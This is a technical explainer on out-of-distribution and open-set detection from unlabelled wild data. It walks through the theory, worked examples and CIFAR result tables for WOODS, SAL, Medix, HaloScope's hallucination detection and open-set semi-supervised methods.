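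The sigmoid has a property that most losses lack: the penalty for accepting an input, s(x), and the penalty for rejecting it, 1 − s(x), always add up to 1. The average over the wild set therefore splits up just as the accepted share did:

average s over wild = (1 − π) · (1 − average of 1 − s over known) + π · average s over unknown

If two networks have the same average of 1 − s(x) on known images, the one with the lower average on the wild set must also have the lower average on the unknowns. The outlier exposure loss does not guarantee this, because the penalty on known images in the wild set can vary even when the loss on labelled images stays the same.

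### The algorithm step by step

Neural networks normally learn by minimising a single loss without constraints. WOODS turns its constrained problem into a series of such losses using the *augmented Lagrangian method*, a standard technique from optimisation. Let c₁ be the amount by which the average of 1 − s(x) on known images exceeds α, and let c₂ be the amount by which the cross-entropy exceeds τ. Either is negative if the network is within the limit. The loss is

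average s over wild + ψ(c₁, λ₁, β₁) + ψ(c₂, λ₂, β₂)

where

ψ(c, λ, β) = λc + βc²/2 if λ + βc ≥ 0, and −λ²/(2β) otherwise

The multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ are prices for exceeding the limits, and the β terms make large violations cost disproportionately more. If a network is far enough within a limit, ψ no longer depends on c, so training ignores that constraint. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a network that already classifies the known classes.
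2. Draw 128 labelled images and 128 wild ones, compute the loss on them, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. Repeat this for one epoch.
3. Compute c₁ and c₂ on the labelled data. Raise the price of any limit that the network exceeds, by the size of the violation times a learning rate between 0.1 and 2. Lower the price if there is slack.
4. If the network exceeds a limit by more than 0.05, also multiply that limit's β by 1.1 or 1.5.
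5. Return to step 2. The main experiment ran for 100 epochs.

A simplified example shows why the multipliers need to adjust. It ignores the β terms and the classification limit, and sets π to 0.1. A detector that rejects everything has no loss on the wild set, but it exceeds the 5% limit by 0.95, so its total is 0.95λ₁. A perfect detector that rejects exactly 5% of known images has a total of 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Rejecting everything therefore gives the lower total whenever λ₁ is below 0.9, which is 1 − π, and the developer doesn't know π. But if the network did start to reject everything, step 3 with a learning rate of 1 would raise λ₁ by 0.95 after one epoch. In outlier exposure, by contrast, λ stays fixed throughout training.

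Katz-Samuels and colleagues chose this method over two simpler ones. Using a penalty alone requires a β so large that the optimisation becomes unstable, and using multipliers alone works only for convex problems, which have no misleading local minima. The version of the augmented Lagrangian method they start from also assumes convexity. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best solution. In their experiments, though, the average of 1 − s(x) on known images fell to within 0.05 of its limit.

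### What the proposition covers

Proposition 3.1 in the paper concerns a network that solves the smoothed problem on n labelled and m wild samples, with a small tolerance on the limits. With high probability, three things hold:

- Its average s(x) on unknowns exceeds the best achievable value by at most a constant times (ε_n + ε_m)/π.
- Its average of 1 − s(x) on known samples exceeds α by at most a constant times ε_n.
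- Its classification loss exceeds τ by at most a constant times ε_n.

The error term ε_k has two parts. One is √(2 ln(6/δ)/k), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. The other is the *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well networks of the given kind can fit random labels.

"Unknowns" here means samples from P_out, the distribution of the unknowns in the wild set. The proposition does not cover unseen unknowns. It assumes only two known classes, and that some network achieves the best result while reaching the limit α exactly.

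Large neural networks can fit random labels almost perfectly, in which case the second part of ε_k doesn't shrink as the data grows and the bound becomes useless. Katz-Samuels and colleagues respond that their training restrains the network by penalising large weights, starting from a trained classifier and using a small learning rate. They conjecture that having to classify the known images also restrains it. None of this gives a value for the bound. With 25,000 labelled images and δ = 0.05, even the first part alone is about 0.02, and dividing by π = 0.1 makes it 0.2. The proposition supports the choice of loss, but it can't explain error rates as low as those in the experiments.

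### Results on CIFAR-100

For the main test, Katz-Samuels and colleagues split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100 in half, using one half as labelled data and the other as the known part of the wild set. The unknowns came from one of five datasets: house numbers, two versions of a collection of scene photographs, close-ups of textures, and Places365, a larger collection of scenes. For each dataset they built a wild set with π = 0.1, trained a detector, and tested it on other images from the same dataset, so all the unknowns were observed unknowns.

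The table shows FPR95 in percent, averaged over five runs for the methods that use the wild set. The last column is the accuracy on the hundred known classes.

| Method | House numbers | Scenes, shrunk | Scenes, cropped | Textures | Places365 | Average | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score, no wild set | 85.82 | 79.47 | 35.32 | 79.41 | 80.56 | 72.12 | 75.96 |
| Outlier exposure | 1.57 | 0.93 | 3.83 | 27.89 | 60.24 | 18.89 | 71.65 |
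| Energy-based training | 1.47 | 2.68 | 2.52 | 37.26 | 54.67 | 19.72 | 73.46 |
| WOODS | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 17.92 | 37.90 | 11.53 | 74.79 |
| WOODS with a separate detection head | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 9.12 | 29.58 | 7.80 | 75.22 |

Outlier exposure and energy-based training treated every image in the wild set as unknown, although nine in ten were known. Their average FPR95 was still under 20%, compared with 72% for the energy score without a wild set. This fits the calculation above, in which contamination narrows the gap between known and unknown images but does not change their order.

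WOODS improved on outlier exposure by 7.4 points on average. Almost 90% of that gain came from Textures and Places365, because every method that used the wild set was close to zero on the other three datasets. WOODS also classified known images about three points more accurately. On CIFAR-10, the methods ranked in the same order but the differences were smaller, with an average FPR95 of 7.4% for outlier exposure, 3.8% for WOODS and 2.8% for the variant. The advantage of WOODS over outlier exposure depends on contamination and disappears when the wild set contains only unknowns.

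The energy score's accuracy is not directly comparable with the rest because, according to Du and colleagues, the methods without a wild set were trained on all 50,000 labelled images, twice as many as the others.

The test was also easier than real deployment because Katz-Samuels and colleagues chose settings, such as the learning rate for the multipliers, using a validation set that contained images they knew to be unknown. A developer with only a wild set has no such images. Katz-Samuels and colleagues suggest instead holding back part of the wild set and choosing the model that accepts the fewest of those images while rejecting no more than a share α of known images. The theory of Blanchard and colleagues supports this, with the usual 1/π penalty.

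Even in this test, WOODS accepted 38% of the images from Places365. In *LoD*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that labelled known images dominate the training of methods like WOODS, so the network tends to treat unknown images as known. At π = 0.1, only about 13 of the 256 images in a WOODS training step are unknown.

### The variant with a separate head

The variant, WOODS-alt, replaces the energy with a single detection score from a small additional network, or head. The head takes the classifier's features as input and has one hidden layer of 300 units. The constraints and the algorithm stay the same, but a hinge loss replaces the sigmoid loss. Proposition 3.1 is about the sigmoid loss, so it does not cover the variant. Du and colleagues list the variant's results as "WOODS", so their comparison shows 7.80 rather than 11.53.

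Judging by FPR95 alone would overstate its lead over WOODS. Both have an average AUROC of 0.974, and on Places365 the variant's AUROC is slightly lower, at 0.906 compared with 0.912.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues expect the variant to do worse on unseen unknowns because it starts without a useful score. Before any training on wild data, the energy of an ordinary classifier already separates many unknown images from known ones, and WOODS only adjusts it. A new head starts with random weights and does no better than guessing, so everything it learns about unknowns comes from those in the wild set. If a different kind of unknown turns up later, WOODS may still benefit from the original energy score, but the head has no comparable score to start from. They say they saw this in some experiments, but they give no figures for the variant.

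## Can the outliers be filtered out of the mixture first?

WOODS trains on the whole wild set and uses constraints to limit the damage from the known images in it. SAL ("Separate And Learn"), by Du and colleagues, instead picks out the wild images that are probably unknown, discards the rest, and trains on the selection as if it were an outlier set. In their test with a tenth of the wild images unknown, about a third of the images SAL selects are known, yet its detector makes far fewer errors than WOODS.

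### How SAL selects candidate outliers

SAL's filter uses gradients. The gradient of the loss for one image is a list of numbers, one per weight, showing how the loss would change if that weight changed. A trained classifier classifies most known images well, so their gradients are close to zero. Unknown images tend to have larger gradients.

Computing a gradient requires a label, and wild images have none, so SAL uses the class that the classifier predicts. With cross-entropy, the gradient for a logit is p(y | x) − 1 for the predicted class and p(y | x) for every other class. If the classifier gives its top class a probability of 99%, the gradient for that class's logit is only −0.01. If it gives two classes 50% each, the gradients for their logits are −0.5 and 0.5. Backpropagation computes the gradients of all the weights from these logit gradients.

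The method has seven steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled known images.
2. Average the gradients of those images, using their true labels. This is the reference gradient.
3. For each wild image x, compute the gradient with the predicted label and subtract the reference. Call the result g(x).
4. Find the direction v, a vector of length 1, that maximises the sum of (g(x) · v)² over the wild images. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that contains all the g(x).
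5. Give each wild image the filter score F(x) = (g(x) · v)².
6. Choose a threshold t that, for example, 95% of the labelled known images fall below. The wild images above it are the *candidate outliers*.
7. Add a detection layer to the classifier and train it to give labelled known images positive scores and candidate outliers negative ones, while the network continues to learn the known classes.

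Suppose each gradient g(x) has only two numbers. Nine known images have gradients no longer than 0.2, and one unknown image has the gradient (3, 4). The direction of greatest spread, v, is then almost exactly (0.6, 0.8), the direction of the unknown image's gradient. The unknown image scores about 25, while no known image scores above 0.04.

The direction comes from the wild set, so the filter adapts to the unknowns in it. When Du and colleagues replaced the score with GradNorm, an existing score that uses a gradient's length but ignores its direction, the average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 rose from 1.9% to 23.8%. Replacing the predicted labels with random ones had a larger effect, raising FPR95 to 57.4%. This is because a random label is nearly always wrong when there are a hundred classes, so known images have large gradients too.

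The filter will probably also miss an unknown image if the classifier is almost certain about it, as it was about the house number in the first section, because the gradient is then close to zero.

### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 1 bounds the two errors of the filter: the share of known wild images that it wrongly flags and the share of unknown ones that it misses. It has four main conditions:

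- The loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most b times as much as the weights do.
- Some network classifies the known classes almost perfectly. R* is the lowest average loss that any network of the given kind can reach.
- For every network that classifies the known classes well, the average gradient over the wild data differs from the average over the known data by more than ζ. This gap must be large enough compared with R*.
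- The labelled set (n images) and the wild set (m images) are large compared with d, the number of weights.

With probability at least 0.9,

known images wrongly flagged ≤ 8bR*/t + sampling error

unknown images missed ≤ max(0, 1 − D/π) / (1 − t/F_max) + sampling error

Here D is roughly ζ² minus a term involving R*, and F_max is an upper limit on the filter score. The first bound holds because, if known images score at most 8bR* on average, at most a fraction 8bR*/t of them can score above t.

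The second bound depends on unknown images having a high average score. To show this, we ignore sampling error and assume the known images have scores near zero.

1. The average of g(x) over the wild set has length ζ or more. Projecting every g(x) on the direction of that average gives squares that average at least ζ².
2. SAL chooses v to maximise the sum of these squares, so the average filter score over the wild set is also at least ζ².
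3. Only a share π of the wild images contributes to it, so the average score of the unknown images is at least ζ²/π.

For a given kind of unknown, the guarantee gets weaker as the unknowns become rarer, because ζ depends on π. If the average gradients of known and unknown images are a distance G apart, then ζ is at most πG, so ζ²/π is at most πG², which shrinks as π falls.

Theorem 2 says when the main term in the second bound disappears. It is enough that

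ζ ≥ 2.011 √(8bR*) + 1.011 √π

Theorem 3 shows that, with probability at least 0.89, the loss of the detector trained in step 7 on known data and the unknowns in the wild set exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most the sum of a term for missed unknowns, a term for wrongly flagged known images, and sampling error. The theorem requires larger samples than Theorem 1 and a threshold that isn't too high. The term for wrongly flagged images contains the factor (1 − π)/π, the number of known wild images per unknown one, which is 9 at π = 0.1 and 99 at π = 0.01.

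Du and colleagues checked the condition in Theorem 2 with CIFAR-100 as the known data and Textures as the unknowns. If R* is close to zero and π = 0.1, ζ only has to exceed 0.32, and they report that it easily does. The main term is then zero, but the filter still missed 30% of the unknown images in this setting, so the sampling error has to account for all of these misses.

That part of the bound is too loose to be useful here. For missed unknowns, it includes a constant times √(d/n)/π. The experiments use a Wide ResNet-40-2 with about 2.2 million weights (d) and 25,000 labelled images (n), so at π = 0.1 this expression is about 94. A bound on a share is uninformative once it exceeds 1. The check on ζ is also weak evidence, because it depends on the units of the loss. Multiplying the loss by ten makes ζ ten times larger and the condition easier to meet, but the filter would still flag the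 same images.

The theorems do match the general pattern of the measurements. Du and colleagues report that the bound on missed unknowns and the measured share of unknowns missed both fall and then rise as π grows.

### How clean are the candidate outliers?

The table gives the measured errors for CIFAR-100 and Textures. The two error rates and π determine the share of known images among the candidates.

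| π | Unknown images missed | Known images wrongly flagged | Known share of the candidates | FPR95 of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 37% | 3.1% | 48% | 5.77% |
| 0.1 | 30% | 3.7% | 32% | 5.73% |
| 0.2 | 22% | 4.5% | 19% | 5.71% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 4.7% | 6% | 5.64% |
| 0.9 | 26% | 4.8% | 1% | 5.88% |

In a wild set of 10,000 images at π = 0.1, the filter would flag 700 of the 1,000 unknown images and 333 (3.7%) of the 9,000 known ones. About a third of the 1,033 candidate outliers would therefore be known images. At π = 0.05, about half would be.

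The filter works better when the classifier is more accurate. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, it missed 17% of the Textures images and wrongly flagged 1.8% of the known ones, so about 16% of the candidates were known images.

### Why the detector tolerates the errors

FPR95 barely changes as the share of known images among the candidate outliers rises from 1% to 48%. This is partly because SAL trains only on labelled known images and candidate outliers. It doesn't use the wild images below the threshold, so an unknown image that the filter misses is left out of training rather than mislabelled. The detector may learn nearly as much from 700 texture photographs as from 1,000.

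In one variant, Du and colleagues added the images below the threshold to the training set as known. In the example above, this would label 300 unknown images as known, along with 8,667 that really are known. The average FPR95 improved slightly, from 1.88% to 1.72%, although on house numbers it rose from 0.07% to 1.23%.

Wrongly flagged known images are a more serious problem, because training teaches the detector to reject images like them. But these are the known images with unusually large gradients along v, not a random sample of the known data. Suppose for simplicity that the filter flags every known image of some unusual kind and no other known images. At π = 0.1, this kind makes up 3.7% of the labelled images but 32% of the candidates, so an ideal detector would reject it. The remaining 96.3% of known images never appear among the candidates, so training does not teach the detector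 to reject them.

This kind of damage does not show up in FPR95, because the metric allows the detector to reject 5% of known images. About 5% of the labelled known images score above SAL's threshold, so the filter should flag no more than about 5% of the known images in the wild set. A detector can reject all of these and stay within the 5% limit.

AUROC, which counts every known image, falls on Textures from 0.992 at π = 0.5 to 0.987 at π = 0.1 and 0.971 at π = 0.05. A developer who could tolerate rejecting only 1% of known images would probably see performance worsen more than FPR95 shows.

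FPR95 does not stay flat on every dataset either. On Places365, it rises from 1.3% at π = 0.5 to 3.5% at π = 0.1 and 6.2% at π = 0.05.

The detector also generalises beyond the images that the filter found. Du and colleagues tested the filter score directly as a detector on the test images, without step 7. Its FPR95 on Textures was 36%, similar to the share of unknowns that the filter missed, compared with 5.7% for the trained detector. Across the five datasets, the average FPR95 was 33.6% for the filter score and 1.9% for the trained detector.

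A poor filter can give worse results than no filter. With GradNorm as the filter score, the average FPR95 was 23.8%, compared with 18.9% for outlier exposure, which uses the wild set without filtering.

### Results on the unknowns in the wild set

The main comparison repeats the WOODS experiment on CIFAR-100 with π = 0.1, so all the unknowns are observed. SAL's average FPR95 is 1.88%, compared with 7.80% for the WOODS variant with a separate detection head. Nearly 90% of the improvement comes from Places365, where FPR95 falls from 29.6% to 3.5%. On Textures it falls from 9.1% to 5.7%, and on the other three datasets it is close to zero for both methods.

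SAL classifies the known images slightly less accurately than the WOODS variant (73.7% compared with 75.2%). Both methods used the same 25,000 labelled images, so a shortage of labels doesn't explain the difference.

SAL averages 0.71% on CIFAR-10. Du and colleagues compare this with 3.77% for WOODS, but that figure is for the original energy-based version. The like-for-like comparison would be with the variant's 2.8%.

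Unknown classes that resemble the known ones are harder to detect. Du and colleagues took the first 50 classes of CIFAR-100 as known and mixed images from the other 50 into the wild set. FPR95 was 29.7% for SAL and 41.3% for WOODS. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the unknowns, it was 24.5% for SAL and 38.9% for WOODS. SAL therefore accepted about a quarter or more of the unknown images in both tests, even though the wild set contained images from the same classes. Tests that use house numbers and textures as the unknowns make the problem seem easier than it often is, because those images look so different from the CIFAR classes.

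### Medix: filtering with a median

Medix, which first appeared in October 2025, keeps SAL's training stage but replaces the filter. It starts from the same gradients, with predicted labels for the wild images. It then compares the average gradient of the labelled known images with the *element-wise median* of the wild gradients, which is the median of each number in the gradient taken separately. When *Medix* mixed more and more house numbers into a set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the two grew steadily. The filter reverses this process by removing the wild images that are responsible for the distance:

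1. Measure the distance between the wild median and the known average.
2. For each wild image, calculate how much the distance would shrink without it.
3. Move the k images with the largest effect to the candidate outliers.
4. Repeat until no remaining image has an effect larger than a small constant ε, or until a maximum number of rounds.

Suppose the gradient is a single number, the known average is 0, and the wild images have the values −0.1, 0, 0.1, 5 and 6. Their mean is 2.2, but their median is only 0.1, because a median does not depend on how extreme the outliers are. Removing either 5 or 6 lowers the median to 0.05, while removing any one of the other three raises it to at least 2.5. The filter therefore removes both 5 and 6, which lowers the median to 0.

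Removing 5 has the same effect as removing 6. For each number in the gradient, the effect of removing an image depends only on which side of the median it is on. SAL's score, in contrast, grows with the square of the distance along v.

*Medix* gives two bounds for an ideal version of this filter. The ideal filter knows how many of the wild images are known, examines every subset of that size, and keeps the one whose median is closest to the known average. Apart from an error that shrinks as the wild set grows,

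known images wrongly discarded ≤ π/(1 − π)

unknown images missed ≤ (1 − π)/(2π) + a term that is small if the unknown gradients are far from the known ones

The first bound follows from counting. The filter keeps as many images as there are known ones, so for every known image it discards, it keeps an unknown one. It therefore can't discard more known images than there are unknown ones, which limits the share of known images discarded to π/(1 − π). This bound is 11% at π = 0.1, but from π = 0.5 upwards it is at least 100% and has no effect.

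The argument doesn't use the median. Even a filter that kept the right number of images at random would discard a share π of the known images on average, which is within the bound.

The second bound does use the median, but its first term is 450% at π = 0.1 and drops below 100% only when π exceeds a third. The bound also assumes π is at most 0.5, so the two bounds can both be informative only when π is between a third and a half. The main experiments use π = 0.5, where the first bound is uninformative and the second allows the filter to miss half of the unknown images.

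Finding the best subset exactly would take far too much computation, so Medix removes images greedily. It removes 4,000 to 20,000 images at a time, but calculates each image's effect as if only that image were being removed. *Medix* acknowledges that its theorems cover the ideal filter and that only the experiments support the greedy algorithm.

There is little evidence on the algorithm's filter errors. *Medix* reports an error of 12.5%, but only in a simulation with two-dimensional points. The text defines this error as the share of unknown points that the filter misses, while a figure caption defines it as the share of known points among the candidates. *Medix* reports nothing equivalent to SAL's measurements on CIFAR-100.

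*Medix* says that its method outperforms all the baselines, but its results tables omit SAL, even though the paper describes SAL and borrows SAL's second stage. The two papers can still be compared, because Du and colleagues also report results for π = 0.5 on CIFAR-100. Their figures for outlier exposure, energy-based training and WOODS match those in *Medix* to the second decimal. The table compares the results, as FPR95 in percent.

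| Method, π = 0.5 | House numbers | Scenes, shrunk | Scenes, cropped | Textures | Places365 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 2.86 | 1.25 | 4.13 | 22.86 | 40.21 | 14.26 |
| WOODS | 0.17 | 1.24 | 0.48 | 9.95 | 21.87 | 6.74 |
| Medix | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 8.02 | 15.99 | 5.03 |
| SAL | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 5.64 | 1.27 | 1.40 |

SAL has the lowest error on all five datasets, and on Places365 Medix accepts more than twelve times as many unknown images. (*Medix* prints an average of 5.42 for its own method, but the five figures average 5.03.)

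Medix's results may also overstate how well it would work in practice, because *Medix* chose k and ε to maximise detection performance, which a developer cannot measure without labelled unknowns. WOODS did better than Medix in a larger test, with the thousand classes of ImageNet as the known data and Textures as the unknowns. Its FPR95 was 5.4%, compared with 7.5% for Medix.

One experiment in *Medix* does show how much the filter matters. It kept the second stage but chose the wild images with the lowest softmax confidence as candidates. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, FPR95 was 35% on house numbers and 56% on Textures. As with GradNorm, filtering this way was worse than not filtering, since outlier exposure on the unfiltered wild set gave 3% and 23%.

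### Filtering the answers of a language model

The same approach can be applied to hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements by language models. A deployed model produces unlabelled answers, perhaps mostly true. *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) describes these answers with the usual mixture formula, where truthful answers replace the known samples and π is the share of hallucinations.

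HaloScope has no labelled set of truthful answers to serve as a reference, however. It takes the model's internal representation of each answer, subtracts the average over all the answers, and finds the k directions of greatest spread, v₁ to v_k. The score is

score(x) = (1/k) Σ_j σ_j (f(x) · v_j)²

where f(x) is the centred representation and σ_j, the singular value, measures the spread along direction j. HaloScope treats answers above a threshold as hallucinations and the rest as truthful, and trains a small classifier to separate the two groups. Unlike SAL, it uses both sides of the threshold, so every filter error becomes a wrong training label.

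The score measures only how far an answer is from the average. *HaloScope* assumes that distant answers are false, arguing that hallucinations are a minority and behave unusually. If a model were wrong most of the time, the true answers might be the unusual ones. In practice, HaloScope also uses 100 labelled question-answer pairs to choose the threshold, the number of directions and the layer of the network.

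On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, HaloScope reached an AUROC of 0.786 with LLaMA-2-7b. The same classifier trained on true labels reached 0.810, and the best earlier method reached 0.680. But the test set contains only about 200 questions, which gives each AUROC a standard error of roughly 0.03, so the small gap between HaloScope and the classifier trained on true labels is uncertain.

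Later results are much less favourable. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 methods on 17 datasets and four newer models. Two of the three researchers who developed HaloScope were on the team. On question answering, HaloScope's average AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.61, depending on the model. SAPLMA, a classifier trained on labelled answers, scored between 0.74 and 0.81. Even perplexity, which only measures how improbable the answer is under the model, scored between 0.67 and 0.76.

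The cause of the drop is unclear because several things changed at once. The benchmark used different models and mostly different datasets. Another language model judged which answers were true, whereas the original test measured their similarity to a reference answer. By default, the benchmark also averaged the representations of all the words in an answer, while HaloScope originally used only that of the last word.

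Another response to the shortage of labels is to avoid filtering. In *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prompt a language model to write truthful and hallucinated answers, then train a detector on them, with labels taken from the prompts. They report an improvement of 6.55% over a competitive baseline. However, hallucinations that a model produces on request may differ from the ones it produces by mistake.

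## How do open-set classifiers treat new classes in their unlabelled data?

WOODS and SAL train a detector alongside a classifier for the known classes. A single classifier can do both jobs if it has K + 1 outputs, K for the known classes and one for anything new. The last output has no labelled examples, so the classifier has to learn it from the wild set. Da, Yu and Zhou named this task *learning with augmented classes* in 2014. They assumed that the boundaries between classes run through regions with few samples. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues dropped that assumption in *An Unbiased Risk Estimator for Learning with Augmented Classes* (2020) and used the mixture formula instead.

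### An error estimate without labelled unknowns

The aim is to minimise the classifier's average loss on the inputs it receives in use:

R = (1 − π) · E_in[ℓ(f(x), y)] + π · E_out[ℓ(f(x), new)]

E_in and E_out are averages over known and unknown samples, and ℓ(f(x), y) is the loss for the output f(x) when the right answer is y. Labelled samples give the first average. The second needs samples of the new class alone, so the developer calculates it by the same subtraction as in positive-unlabelled learning:

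π · E_out[ℓ(f(x), new)] = E_wild[ℓ(f(x), new)] − (1 − π) · E_in[ℓ(f(x), new)]

Substituting this into the first formula gives

R = E_wild[ℓ(f(x), new)] + (1 − π) · E_in[ℓ(f(x), y) − ℓ(f(x), new)]

The first term treats every wild image as new. The second corrects this for images from known classes by subtracting their loss for the label "new" and adding their loss for the right label. A developer can estimate both terms from labelled and wild samples. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over random draws of the data.

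For example, let the loss be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and let π be 0.2. On held-out labelled images, the classifier gives the right class for 90%, a wrong known class for 4% and "new" for 6%. It assigns 80% of the wild images to known classes. Then R = 0.80 + 0.8 × (0.10 − 0.94) = 0.128, so the classifier is wrong on 12.8% of its inputs. Errors on known images account for 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points. The other 4.8 points come from new images, which make up 20% of the inputs, so the classifier misses 4.8/20 = 24% of the new images.

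Zhang and colleagues derived the estimate for one-versus-rest losses, which score each class separately. Shu, He and colleagues (2023), in *A Generalized Unbiased Risk Estimator for Learning with Augmented Classes*, proved the simpler form above, which works with any loss. With n labelled and m wild samples, they bound the excess of R over the best achievable value by a constant times

2(1 − π)/√n + 1/√m

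The 1/π penalty is absent only because R weights errors on the new class by π. If π is 0.01, a classifier that never predicts "new" adds just one percentage point to its error rate. Finding the miss rate still requires dividing by π.

The minus sign in the formula causes problems with neural networks because it can make the estimated loss on the new class negative, which the true loss can never be. A flexible network can memorise the labelled images and give them almost no probability of being new. Their loss for the label "new" then becomes very large, because cross-entropy has no upper limit. The formula subtracts this loss, so the estimated risk keeps falling even if the classifier gets worse. Shu and colleagues add a penalty whenever the estimated loss on the new class drops below zero. On photographs of house numbers, this gave an accuracy of 86.5%, compared with 73.4% for the usual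 remedy of replacing negative estimates with zero. That remedy is a special case of their penalty with fixed settings, so some of the gain may come from tuning.

In the main test on house numbers, six digits were known and four were new. The classifier had 24,000 labelled images and 25,000 wild ones, with π = 0.4. An ordinary softmax classifier, which assigns every image to a known class, reached 56.4% accuracy. It could not have exceeded 60%, because four in ten test images showed new digits. Rejecting images with a top probability below 0.95 raised accuracy to 72.0%, and Bendale and Boult's OpenMax reached 78.6%. The two methods that used the wild set did better. Zhang and colleagues' estimator reached 83.5%, and the newer method reached 87.3%.

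The benefit of wild data varies between datasets. Zhang and colleagues measured how well their neural network separated new classes from known ones. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.852, compared with 0.699 for the best method without wild data. On house numbers the figures were 0.912 and 0.910, and on handwritten digits the method without wild data was slightly ahead.

### When the known classes change

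The estimate requires a value for π, which the developer must get by mixture proportion estimation, subject to the limits on identifiability described earlier. In a test on handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues found that underestimating the share of known images did much more harm than overestimating it. If the estimate is too low, the formula subtracts too little, and the remaining known images count as new.

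The derivation also assumes that the known part of the wild set has the same distribution as the labelled data. Both teams relax this to let some known classes become rarer and others more common. If q_k is the share of known class k in the wild set, and E_k is the average over that class, the risk is

R = E_wild[ℓ(f(x), new)] + Σ_k q_k · E_k[ℓ(f(x), k) − ℓ(f(x), new)]

The developer now has to estimate a separate q_k for each class. When Shu and colleagues changed how common the known digits were, the standard version's accuracy fell rapidly, while the adapted version stayed accurate.

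Neither version allows a change in what a known class looks like, so both would fail in the earlier example of the night-time camera.

Xu, Chen and Gao (2025), in *On the Learning with Augmented Class via Forests*, apply the same subtraction inside decision trees, which divide the input space into regions. In each region they estimate

share of new samples = 1 − (1 − π) · (share of labelled samples in the region) / (share of wild samples in the region)

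In the brightness example, this gives 64% for the dark images and 1.2% for the medium ones. The method chooses splits that make the regions purer and stops before they contain too few samples for a reliable estimate. It then labels the most suspicious wild samples as new, up to a share π of the set, and uses these labels to grow the trees deeper. It still needs π as an input. (Readers who compare the papers should watch the symbol θ, which stands for the unknown share in this one and for the known share in the other two.)

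### When labels are scarce

In *open-set semi-supervised learning*, the developer has only a few labelled images per known class and uses the wild set mainly to train the network to recognise those classes better. Many methods build on FixMatch, which was designed for unlabelled data without unknowns. If the network gives an unlabelled image's most likely class a probability above a threshold such as 0.95, FixMatch uses that class as a *pseudo-label* and trains the network to predict it for a heavily distorted copy of the image. If the wild set contains an unknown class such as trucks, a truck may get the pseudo-label "horse", and the network trains on the mistake.

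Some open-set classifiers try to detect unlabelled examples of new classes and exclude them from pseudo-labelling. OpenMatch (Saito, Kim and Saenko, 2021) trains one yes-or-no detector for each known class. It uses a pseudo-label only if the classifier is confident and the detector for the predicted class gives a probability above 0.5.

With few labels, a filter meant to remove images of unknown classes can discard nearly all the unlabelled data. In *SSB*, Fan, Kukleva and colleagues (2023) tested one on CIFAR-10, with six animal classes as known and 25 labels per class. The classifier used only 0.29% of the unlabelled images and reached 47.2% accuracy on the known classes. When they instead kept every image with a confident pseudo-label, whether or not its class was known, the classifier used 94% of the images and accuracy rose to 91.7%. Much of the problem was the detector's threshold.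 After they tuned the detector to keep about as many known images as the confidence rule did, accuracy with filtering was 86.5%.

The unknown images even improved accuracy. Using the true labels to remove all of them from the confident images reduced accuracy from 91.7% to 88.3%. Fan and colleagues attribute this to some unknown images resembling the known classes. In CIFAR-100, for instance, the unknown images with the pseudo-label "sea" had the sea in the background. Such images have the wrong label but show useful variations in the class's appearance.

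### Keeping the unknowns in training

Fan and colleagues found that training the classifier on unknown images as if they were known made unknowns harder to detect. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.897 to 0.635 when the classifier used all the images it was confident about. This training pulled the features of known and unknown images together, but the detector works by telling them apart. SSB therefore gives the classifier and the detector a small network each, placed between the shared features and the final layer. This raised the AUROC to 0.948 without hurting the classifier. A single small network shared by both did not help.

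SSB also gives the detectors extra negative examples. If the "cat" detector gives a wild image a probability below 0.01, the image becomes a training example of "not a cat". This label is less likely to be wrong than a pseudo-label, because ruling out one class is easier than picking the right one. Without this step, the AUROC was 0.900.

BDMatch, the method in *Binary Decomposition* (Hang and Zhang, 2024), builds its whole classifier from yes-or-no questions, one for each known class. If the known classes are six animals, the correct answer to all six questions is "no" for a truck, even though none of the six labels fits it. The classifier rejects an image if every answer is "no".

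This gives each problem far more negatives than positives. With 50 equally common known classes, each problem has 49 labelled negatives for every positive, and the unknowns in the wild set add more negatives. BDMatch compensates by shifting the scores towards the rarer answer, using a running average of its predictions to decide how far. It also lets each problem weight different parts of the image. As with SSB, using the true labels to remove the unknowns made the classifier worse. With 20 known classes from CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 58.1% to 54.8%, though this comparison used a single random seed.

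The table shows results from Hang and Zhang for CIFAR-100, with 50 known classes and the other 50 as observed unknowns. "Known" is the accuracy on known images when the classifier cannot reject them. "Overall" is the accuracy averaged over classes when it can reject images, with all the unknowns counted as a 51st class. IOMatch (2023) also keeps the unknowns, by training an extra class for them.

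| Method | Known, 4 labels per class | Known, 25 labels | Overall, 4 labels | Overall, 25 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 48.9% | 68.8% | – | – |
| OpenMatch | 33.7% | 66.5% | 7.0% | 49.8% |
| SSB | 49.9% | 68.9% | 26.6% | 36.3% |
| IOMatch | 56.3% | 69.8% | 46.4% | 60.8% |
| BDMatch | 59.4% | 71.8% | 55.2% | 68.2% |

FixMatch has no mechanism for handling unknowns, yet it classified known images better than OpenMatch did, by 15 points with four labels per class. In this test, OpenMatch's filter reduced accuracy on known images more than the unknowns did.

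The overall figures also depend on where each method sets its threshold. With 25 labels, SSB's 36.3% means that it accepted and correctly labelled only 35–37% of the known images. It labelled 69% correctly when it could not reject any, so it rejected about half of the images it would have got right. SSB's detector may still rank images well, but a user who adopts this threshold would wrongly reject many known images.

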